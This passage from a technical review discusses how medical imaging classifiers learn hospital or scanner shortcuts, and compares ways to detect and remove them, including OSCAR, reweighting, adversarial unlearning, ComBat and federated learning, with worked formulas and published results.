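| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants tended to reject the shortcut model only if they had both a warning and a concept test, which measures a model's response to a feature the user names in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective for people who didn't know what to look for. The ratings suggest that saliency maps helped slightly more than that, since people without a warning rated the shortcut model one point lower than the normal one when they saw SmoothGrad maps, though their median rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting it. Radiologists reading maps of X-rays might do better or worse than these participants did with dogs.

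Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the similarity scores in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In a simple test with drawings of shapes, maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the measure that gives an ideal map 1.000, so a high score may mean very little. They instead trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, and then a classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

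Even a diffuse shortcut therefore leaves information in the maps, though people often can't see it. Cardozo and colleagues had to build many networks with the same known shortcut to extract that information, which a developer looking for an unknown shortcut can't do.

Researchers have nevertheless found real shortcuts with saliency maps and similar explanations. Adebayo and colleagues cite work from 2016 that used an explanation method to show that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them. The marker swaps in the COVID-19 study also began with saliency maps. In both cases, a person could see the cue and recognise it as irrelevant. These published successes support using maps to find possible cues, which researchers can then test by editing images, but they don't show how often maps miss a shortcut.

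### Comparing maps across models

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replace the human reader with statistics. Their method, OSCAR, requires three networks: the one under test, one trained to predict the attribute, and a baseline trained to detect the disease on data in which disease and attribute are unrelated. The procedure is:

1. Produce an attribution map, such as a Grad-CAM map, for every test image and network.
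2. Divide the maps into regions and rank the regions in each map by average importance.
3. Take each region's median rank across all images, which gives one list of ranks per network.
4. Measure how closely the tested network's list matches the attribute network's list, after removing what both share with the baseline.

For the last step, OSCAR uses a partial correlation. If T is the tested network, A the attribute network and B the baseline, it equals

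```
(r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)]
```

where r is the ordinary correlation between two lists. Suppose T and A each have a correlation of 0.6 with the baseline because all three networks give the centre of the chest a high rank. If T and A have a correlation of 0.36 with each other, the baseline explains all of it and the partial correlation is 0. If they have a correlation of 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.84.

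Achara and colleagues used sex as the attribute. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect effusion on 10,000 CheXpert images. In all but 50 of the images, women had effusion and men did not. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the images. As they added more images that broke the pattern, the correlation fell towards zero and worst-group accuracy rose. After full balancing, a probe could still predict sex from one network design almost as well as before (AUC 0.909, down from 0.924). For another design, the probe's AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.758, so balancing sometimes also reduces encoding of the attribute.

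The researchers also reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR linked to the attribute. For a network that identified blond hair in photographs of celebrities, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while using shifted versions of the map left it at about 21%. This is good evidence that OSCAR had found regions the network used. The same correction hardly helped on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for another. The signs of sex seem to be spread across the X-ray, so there may be no small region to suppress. A scanner's signature would probably be hard to suppress for the same reason.

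OSCAR's p-values are likely to be too small because its significance test shuffles regions as if they were independent, but Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so neighbouring regions have similar values. OSCAR also assumes that all the images are roughly aligned. Its largest practical limitation is that the baseline network requires data where each site has both classes, so developers can't train it when positive and negative cases come from entirely different sites. Developers who have both classes at each site can measure worst-group accuracy directly, and OSCAR then adds information about where the shortcut is.

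### What each test requires

The tests that still work under a complete split examine how individual images affect a trained model's output. The other tests need patients with the same diagnosis from different sites.

| Test | What it needs | What it can show | Works under a complete split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Site labels, internal features | Whether the model encodes the site | No, because site and diagnosis are the same label |
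| Shortcut testing (Brown and colleagues) | Site labels, both classes at each site, many retrained models | Whether error rates depend on the encoding | No |
| *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* | Site labels, internal features, final-layer weights | Whether disease and site classifiers use similar features | No, because the weights match automatically |
| OSCAR (Achara and colleagues) | Site labels, balanced data, aligned images, maps from three models | Whether the model and a site classifier rely on similar regions, and which ones | No |
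| Editing a cue | A suspected cue, the model's scores | How much that cue changes the score | Yes |
| Paired scans | The same specimens on different scanners, the model's scores | How much the scanner changes the score | Yes |
| Saliency map | Usually model internals | Visible, local cues that are worth testing | Yes, but only to suggest cues |

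## Preventing or removing the shortcut

In a complete label split, nothing in the data separates the effect of the disease from the effect of the site, so a remedy has to add information. In a partial split, the training method only has to use information the data already contain. Remedies therefore differ mainly in what developers must supply, which may be new patients, a site label for every case, repeated scans of the same people, or only the images.

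### Recruiting both classes at every site

Developers can prevent most of the problem by collecting positive and negative cases at every site, over the same months and on the same machines. The COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health came close to this design, and a model trained on them did about as well on three outside collections as it did on Henry Ford's own data. Disease rates don't have to be equal across sites, but if they differ, a network can still use the site as a partial clue to the diagnosis.

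Using the same scanner settings at every site helps less. *Machine Learning for Brain MRI Data Harmonisation*, a systematic review, reports that standard protocols do not make scans similar enough and cannot be applied to existing scans. When no site contributes both positive and negative cases, even a small remaining difference between scanners matches the diagnosis in every training case.

Developers who must use existing archives can restrict the comparison to similar cases. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) used 245 slides from brain biopsies that had missed the diseased tissue to test whether models could identify the disease from the surrounding tissue. A model could predict broad disease categories largely from slide size. When the researchers compared only diseases within the same tissue category, slide size no longer explained the results, and the models still beat chance. However,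 this was a narrower test because the models no longer had to separate the broad categories. Like matching on site, restriction can't remove the shortcut when positive and negative cases come from entirely different sites.

### How far a few exceptions go

A small number of cases from the missing groups can change the best classifier a great deal. In the earlier example with a disease feature d and a site feature s, the best classifier under a complete split computed d + 4s and had a within-site AUC of 0.57. Suppose instead that 5% of the cases at each hospital belong to the other class. The best classifier then computes:

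```
log odds of disease = d + log[ (0.95e^(4s) + 0.05) / (0.05e^(4s) + 0.95) ]
```

The second term cannot exceed log 19, or 2.94, whereas 4s was 8 for a typical patient at hospital A. The term now adds nearly the same amount to the score of most patients at A, so it hardly affects their ranking. The within-site AUC rises to about 0.73, close to the 0.76 that the disease feature reaches alone.

Real networks often fall short of this ideal because they can memorise the exceptions. Müller and Berens tested this with training sets in which 95% of the images followed a false association, such as one between patient sex and effusion in CheXpert chest X-rays. On the X-rays, the plain network had an AUC of 0.79 on a test set without the association and 0.46 on one with the association reversed. When they repeated the exceptions during training so that all four combinations of sex and diagnosis were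 equally common, the AUCs rose to 0.88 and 0.84. The exceptions therefore contained enough information to learn the disease much better than the plain network did.

Five per cent of a large data set can be thousands of images, so the experiment doesn't show that a few dozen would be enough to prevent the shortcut. Achara and colleagues found that models relied heavily on sex when only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the pattern. Developers can detect a severe shortcut by testing on a few dozen cases, but they probably need many more in the training data to remove it.

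### Reweighting and worst-group training

Repeating or reweighting the scarce cases requires a site label for every patient. Unlike undersampling, which discards healthy patients and sometimes lowers accuracy as a result, reweighting keeps all the data. To make site and diagnosis independent, developers multiply the training penalty for each case by:

```
weight(site, label) = P(site) × P(label) / P(site, label)
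```

In the earlier example, hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, with disease rates of 30% and 10%. Diseased patients get a weight of 0.67 at A and 2 at B, and healthy patients get 1.14 at A and 0.89 at B. Both hospitals then have an effective disease rate of 20%.

If the split is complete and each hospital has the same number of patients, the two groups that exist each get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so reweighting halves the total penalty and changes nothing else. The formula divides by zero for the other two groups, but they contain no patients to weight. A nearly complete split causes a milder version of the problem. If five of the 1,000 patients at each hospital are exceptions, each exception counts about 200 times as much as an ordinary case, and the network may memorise those ten people.

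Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the model with the smallest penalty in its worst group:

```
minimise over models   max over groups g   (average penalty in group g)
```

In practice, group DRO gives more weight to groups that currently have a high penalty. Under a partial split, a network that relies on the site does badly on healthy patients from the high-rate hospital and diseased patients from the other, so those groups gain weight. This can work well if the groups are large enough to prevent memorisation. Under a complete split, both groups are empty, so group DRO fails for the same reason as worst-group accuracy.

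### Training the site out of the features

Adversarial training tries to remove the site from the network's internal features. One classifier predicts the disease from the features and another predicts the site. The part of the network that produces the features learns to help the first classifier and hinder the second:

```
minimise over features   L(disease) − λ × L(site)
```

L is each classifier's cross-entropy loss, and λ controls how strongly training opposes the site classifier. Software usually implements the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass.

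Under a complete split, the disease labels and the site labels are the same list under two names. Two equally capable classifiers, each trained as well as possible, therefore make the same predictions and have the same penalty L:

```
L − λL = (1 − λ)L
```

No value of λ removes the site information while keeping the signs of disease. If λ is below 1, the network minimises L as it would without the site classifier, and it keeps the shortcut. If λ is above 1, the network maximises L, which means discarding everything that distinguishes the two groups, including the signs of disease. If λ is exactly 1, the objective is the same whichever features the network learns.

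Other ways of measuring site information lead to the same result. *Overview of Scanner Invariant Representations* (2020) describes a penalty on I(z; s), the information that the features z carry about the site s. When s and the diagnosis y are identical, I(z; s) equals I(z; y), so the penalty applies equally to information about the diagnosis.

Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, alternate between two steps. They first train the site classifier to recognise the scanner as well as it can. They then hold it fixed and change the features to make it equally unsure about all N scanners, by minimising a "confusion loss":

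```
confusion loss = − average over patients of  Σₖ (1/N) log pₖ
```

Here pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to scanner k. With two scanners, the loss is 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 2.31 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

Their method can use different patients for learning the disease and for unlearning the scanner, and the second group doesn't need diagnostic labels. This suggests a way to handle data in which all positive cases come from one hospital and all negative cases from another. If healthy volunteers had scans at both hospitals, the site classifier would have only site differences to learn from, and removing them would not automatically remove signs of the disease. Developers would still lose any feature, such as tissue contrast, that reflects both the scanner and the disease.

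An earlier study, *Learning to Unlearn* (Ashraf, Khan and colleagues, 2018), combined four brain MRI collections, one of which contained only one class, to train a classifier that separates people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people. The method assigns each scan to a set of learned prototypes and makes the prototypes as uninformative as possible about the collection. AUC can't be calculated for the single-class collection. On each of the other three, the method beat chance, while ordinary logistic regression did worse than chance. That baseline is suspiciously weak, since a site shortcut alone would not usually reverse the ranking of patients within an unseen collection.

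### What the methods achieved in a direct comparison

Müller and Berens compared adversarial training with three methods that split a network's features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder. Each method adds a penalty for dependence between the parts:

```
minimise   classification penalty + λ × D(z₁, z₂)
```

The methods differ in how they measure D. Distance correlation compares the distances between patients in z₁ with those between the same patients in z₂. Distance correlation and mutual information are each zero only if z₁ and z₂ are independent, but a second network has to estimate mutual information. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are.

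The table gives results for effusion on CheXpert and for drusen (small deposits in the eye) on retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the confounder. "Reversed" means the association in the test set was the opposite of the one in training. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the effusion features; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

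| Method | Effusion AUC, no association | Effusion AUC, reversed | Drusen AUC, reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
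| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with distance correlation works better than rebalancing alone. The drusen results support this, but for effusion the gain is 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. The combination did hide a patient's sex much better than rebalancing alone. Mutual information did about as well but took 52 minutes to train on CheXpert, compared with three minutes for distance correlation and rebalancing.

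They suggest that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation, based on its formula, is that MMD as they used it compares the overall distribution of z₁ with that of z₂. Two identical copies of the same features would therefore have no penalty, even though they are completely dependent.

The benchmark covers associations of up to 98%, but not a complete split. With a complete split, z₁ and z₂ would both have to predict the same labels, which they can't do while remaining independent. On CheXpert, adversarial training without rebalancing already deteriorated once the association exceeded 90%. None of the confounders was a hospital, and the researchers knew in advance which one to remove. Images from different hospitals differ in many ways, so a network might switch to a difference that the chosen penalty missed.

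Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, used gradient reversal to reduce the hospital information in the features of eleven foundation models. Zhang kept each model fixed and trained a small adaptor on its features. The study used 20 breast cancer slides from each of the four largest contributors to TCGA, with patients of similar age and the same sex and race. For UNI, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the AUC for separating two types of breast cancer fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. The disease AUC fell by no more than 0.02 for any model. Some models retained more hospital information, and the hospital AUC for Phikon-v2 was still 0.76.

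Zhang balanced the cancer types across hospitals, so these results show that hospital information can be removed with little loss of diagnostic accuracy when the hospital is unrelated to the diagnosis. They don't show that the adaptor repairs a model that has learned a shortcut, and Zhang did not test it at an unseen hospital. Zhang also kept only the image patches that another model classified confidently, which made the cancer types easy to separate. After adaptation, the accuracy for identifying the hospital from UNI's features was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four hospitals. This suggests that the figure comes from the classifier the adaptor was trained against, and a new classifier trained on the adapted features might identify the hospital more accurately.

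Such gaps in testing are common. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in only 173.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained the foundation models themselves. An index of how far a model groups images by biology rather than by medical centre rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.87 across ten models. Before retraining, one model clustered images from five Dutch centres by centre. Afterwards, it clustered them by the presence of cancer, although the retraining had included none of those centres. Performance on other tasks rose slightly, for example from 54.9 to 56.6 on a collection of slide-level tests. Filiot and colleagues work for or with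 the company that developed the method, so independent tests would be useful.

An encoder can be retrained in this way without the developers' own disease labels, so a complete split in their data can't bias it at that stage. But a classifier later trained on its features can still use any remaining site signal. A lot of site signal remained in the older model Phikon, which improved only from 0.01 to 0.24 on the Dutch images.

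### ComBat and harmonisation

ComBat, which Rahbar applied to a model's features, came from genetics, where researchers use it to correct differences between laboratory batches. For a measurement x, such as the thickness of a brain region, from a patient at site s with diagnosis y, the model is:

```
x = α + βy + γₛ + δₛε
```

Here α is the overall average, β is the effect of the disease, γₛ is the site's shift, δₛ is its spread and ε is the patient's own variation. ComBat estimates these values, pooling information across measurements to steady the estimates for small sites. It then removes the site's part:

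```
corrected x = α + βy + (x − α − βy − γₛ) / δₛ
```

Users can leave the diagnosis out of the model, which sets β to zero. In the earlier example, where the split is complete and the classes differ by 10 units, ComBat then attributes all 10 units to the hospitals and removes them, including any part that the disease caused.

Including the diagnosis in ComBat doesn't solve the problem, because the data can't determine β, the disease effect. At β = 10, ComBat treats the entire difference as disease and preserves it, even if the scanners caused all of it. When the split is nearly complete, the estimate of β depends on the few patients who are exceptions. If chance produces an estimate of 3 when the true effect is zero, the correction adds 3 units to every diseased patient's value and creates a false difference between the classes.

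The correction is also hard to use in practice because it requires y, so developers must know a test patient's diagnosis before they can prepare the data for predicting it. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues measured both problems with brain scans and intensive-care records in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024). They selected patients so that each site had mostly one class, keeping a few exceptions because the calculation would otherwise have no unique solution. In the sepsis task, which predicted death in hospital, each of the 20 sites had only one patient of its rarer class.

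| Task | Site-only baseline (arithmetic) | No correction | ComBat without the label | ComBat with test labels | No correction, balanced sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from brain scans | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Dementia or mild impairment | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Death from sepsis | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The fourth column shows the loss of predictive signal when ComBat was used without the label. Sex can be predicted from the scans with an AUC of 0.92 when the sites are balanced, but ComBat reduced the AUC to 0.70. For sepsis, it removed nearly all the signal. When Nieto and colleagues balanced the classes at every site, ComBat did not cause this loss, but it had no clear benefit either.

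The proposed method, PrettYharmonize, corrects each test patient's data once for every possible diagnosis, predicts from each version and trains a second model to combine the predictions, so it never needs the true test label. On simulated data with a site effect but no disease, it lowered balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected by chance. On the split real data, it scored 0.84 for dementia and 0.86 for sepsis.

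Those last two scores are hard to interpret because site and diagnosis were linked in the test patients the same way as in the training patients. Ranking the test patients by site alone would have scored better. Predicting age from four collections that covered separate age ranges has the same problem. PrettYharmonize reduced the average error from 6.2 to 4.1 years, but guessing the average age in each person's collection would have given an error of about 3.5 years. The method may have recovered real biology, but only a test on data where site doesn't predict diagnosis or age could show that.

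A simpler correction subtracts each site's average features. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) applied this correction to stomach tissue slides and found that ten unlabelled slides from a new hospital were enough to estimate its average. Using the training hospitals' average instead lowered the AUC by only 0.002. This stability is partly guaranteed, because subtracting the same values from every slide at a hospital can't change how a linear classifier ranks those slides. Under a complete split, subtracting site averages from the training data removes the average difference between the classes, as ComBat does when it isn't given the label.

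### Scanning the same people at several sites

Developers can use paired scans to correct the data as well as to test a trained model. Scanning the same volunteers on each machine gives an estimate of the scanner's effect, even if every patient in the training data comes from a single-class site. Nieto and colleagues note that this method avoids accidentally removing biological differences, but costs money and goes out of date as equipment changes. It also corrects only for differences in equipment, so if one hospital's patients are older, a model can still use age as a shortcut.

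*Learning multi-site harmonization of magnetic resonance images without traveling human phantoms* (Liu and Yap, 2024) describes a network that doesn't need repeated scans of the same people. It separates a site's appearance from anatomy and redraws each scan in the style of another site. The paper reports realistic results on more than 6,000 images. In *A three-dimensional deep learning model for inter-site harmonization of structural MR images*, Roca, Kuchcinski and colleagues report success even with large biological differences between sites, which they attribute to their training strategy. But without repeated scans or matched people, such a network needs an assumption about which differences count as appearance. If every scan from site A shows shrunken brain tissue, it's impossible to tell from the images alone whether the cause is disease or equipment.

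*Neuroharmony* notes that ComBat needs a representative sample from each scanner, which makes it unsuitable when a hospital wants a prediction for one new patient scanned on an unfamiliar machine. The paper describes a tool trained on 15,026 brain scans to correct images from scanners it had not seen.

### Cropping, masking and normalising

Changing the images is the easiest remedy because it requires no site labels or new patients. Cropping removes text near the edges, masking hides everything outside the organ, and normalisation gives images a similar brightness or colour. Each method removes only the cues its designers anticipated.

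In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, a network could still tell the American and British collections apart with an AUC of 0.954 after the researchers erased all markings outside the breast. After they also balanced the collections and dropped the diagnostic exams, the network they trained to detect disease still gave higher scores to exams from one scanner model, among which cancer was more common. In pathology, Howard and colleagues could still identify hospitals after colour correction, and Zhang argues that stain normalisation leaves hospital cues in a foundation model's deeper features.

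Weakening the signature helps only a little under a complete split. Suppose normalisation halves the distance between the hospitals in the two-feature example, from 4 standard deviations to 2. The best classifier becomes d + 2s, so the site still has twice the weight of the disease. The within-site AUC rises only from 0.57 to 0.62, and the internal AUC is still 0.94, which overstates how well the classifier detects the disease. Weakening the signature is more useful under a partial split, because learning the disease already helps the network classify the exceptions.

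### When the data stay at each hospital

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without sharing patient data. A server sends the model to every hospital, each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, and the server averages the resulting weights:

```
new weights = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × weights from hospital k
```

Here nₖ is the number of patients at hospital k and n is the total. The procedure repeats over many rounds.

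If hospital A has only diseased patients and hospital B has only healthy ones, each hospital's copy of the model can reach a low penalty by giving every patient the same answer. After long local training, the two copies are so different that their average may work poorly at both hospitals.

Frequent averaging reduces this conflict but produces the shortcut. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, one training step at A moves the weights towards the average features of A's patients, and one step at B moves them away from the average features of B's patients. Averaging the two models then changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the hospitals' average features. In the two-feature example, that difference is 1 for the disease feature and 4 for the site feature, which gives d + 4s, the same classifier that pooling produced.

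Several methods try to stop the local copies from drifting apart. One adds a penalty for moving far from the shared weights:

```
local penalty + (μ/2) × ‖local weights − shared weights‖²
```

Other federated methods correct each hospital's update for its expected difference from the average, or give every hospital a small common set of cases from all classes. These methods aim to make the federated model behave more like one trained on pooled data. When each hospital has only one class, the pooled model also learns the shortcut, so matching it doesn't help. A common set could help, but only if it includes both classes from the same site.

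Some federated methods target differences between scanners. *FedHarmony* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2022) adapted scanner unlearning to data that stay at each hospital, and tested it on brain scans from ABIDE. Diagnoses in ABIDE are far from completely split by site, since imaging centre explained little of their variation in Spisak's sample. *HarmonyTM* combines harmonisation with another form of distributed learning and reports less scanner influence and better classification of Parkinson's disease. Both approaches share the adversarial objective's problem. If each scanner supplies only one class, features that hide the scanner also hide the diagnosis.

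Federated learning also makes the shortcut harder to notice, because no developer can look at all the images together. Hospitals can still report how many positive and negative cases they have, which is enough to calculate the site-only baseline before training.

### When the site carries real information

Lasko and colleagues argue that it is sometimes acceptable for a model to use the hospital as a clue, which is also a reason not to remove site information. Where disease rates really differ, forcing a model to ignore the site can reduce its accuracy by an amount that depends on those rates. Suppose two equally large hospitals have rates of 30% and 10%. If a model's scores have the same distribution at both, any threshold flags the same share of patients at each. A perfect classifier would flag 30% at one and 10% at the other, so the model must misclassify at least 10% of all patients,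 however clear the signs of disease are.

Removing site information can also destroy signs of disease that resemble it, as in Rahbar's brain-scan experiment, where performance at outlining anatomy fell sharply. Nieto and colleagues' results with ComBat are further evidence that the loss can be severe when site and diagnosis are closely linked.

The objection is valid against requiring identical scores at every hospital, but developers can set a weaker requirement, that scores be independent of site among patients with the same diagnosis. Spisak's partial test examines this condition, and a perfect classifier meets it even when disease rates differ between sites. Adversarial training can aim for it by giving the site classifier data from one class of patients at a time, provided that more than one site has patients in that class.

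Developers can also keep the hospital's disease rate out of the image model and add it afterwards. A model trained on balanced data estimates the odds of disease as if half of all patients had it. For use at a hospital with a rate of p, the adjustment is:

```
log odds at the hospital = log odds from the image + log[ p / (1 − p) ]
```

This adds −0.85 at a rate of 30% and −2.20 at a rate of 10%. The clinic can see the adjustment and change it when the rate changes, which it can't easily do with a rate encoded in a network's weights. The formula assumes that the disease looks the same at both hospitals and the image model is properly calibrated.

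None of this justifies using the site as a predictor when positive and negative cases come from entirely different sites, because the apparent disease rates of 100% and 0% only reflect how somebody assembled the data.
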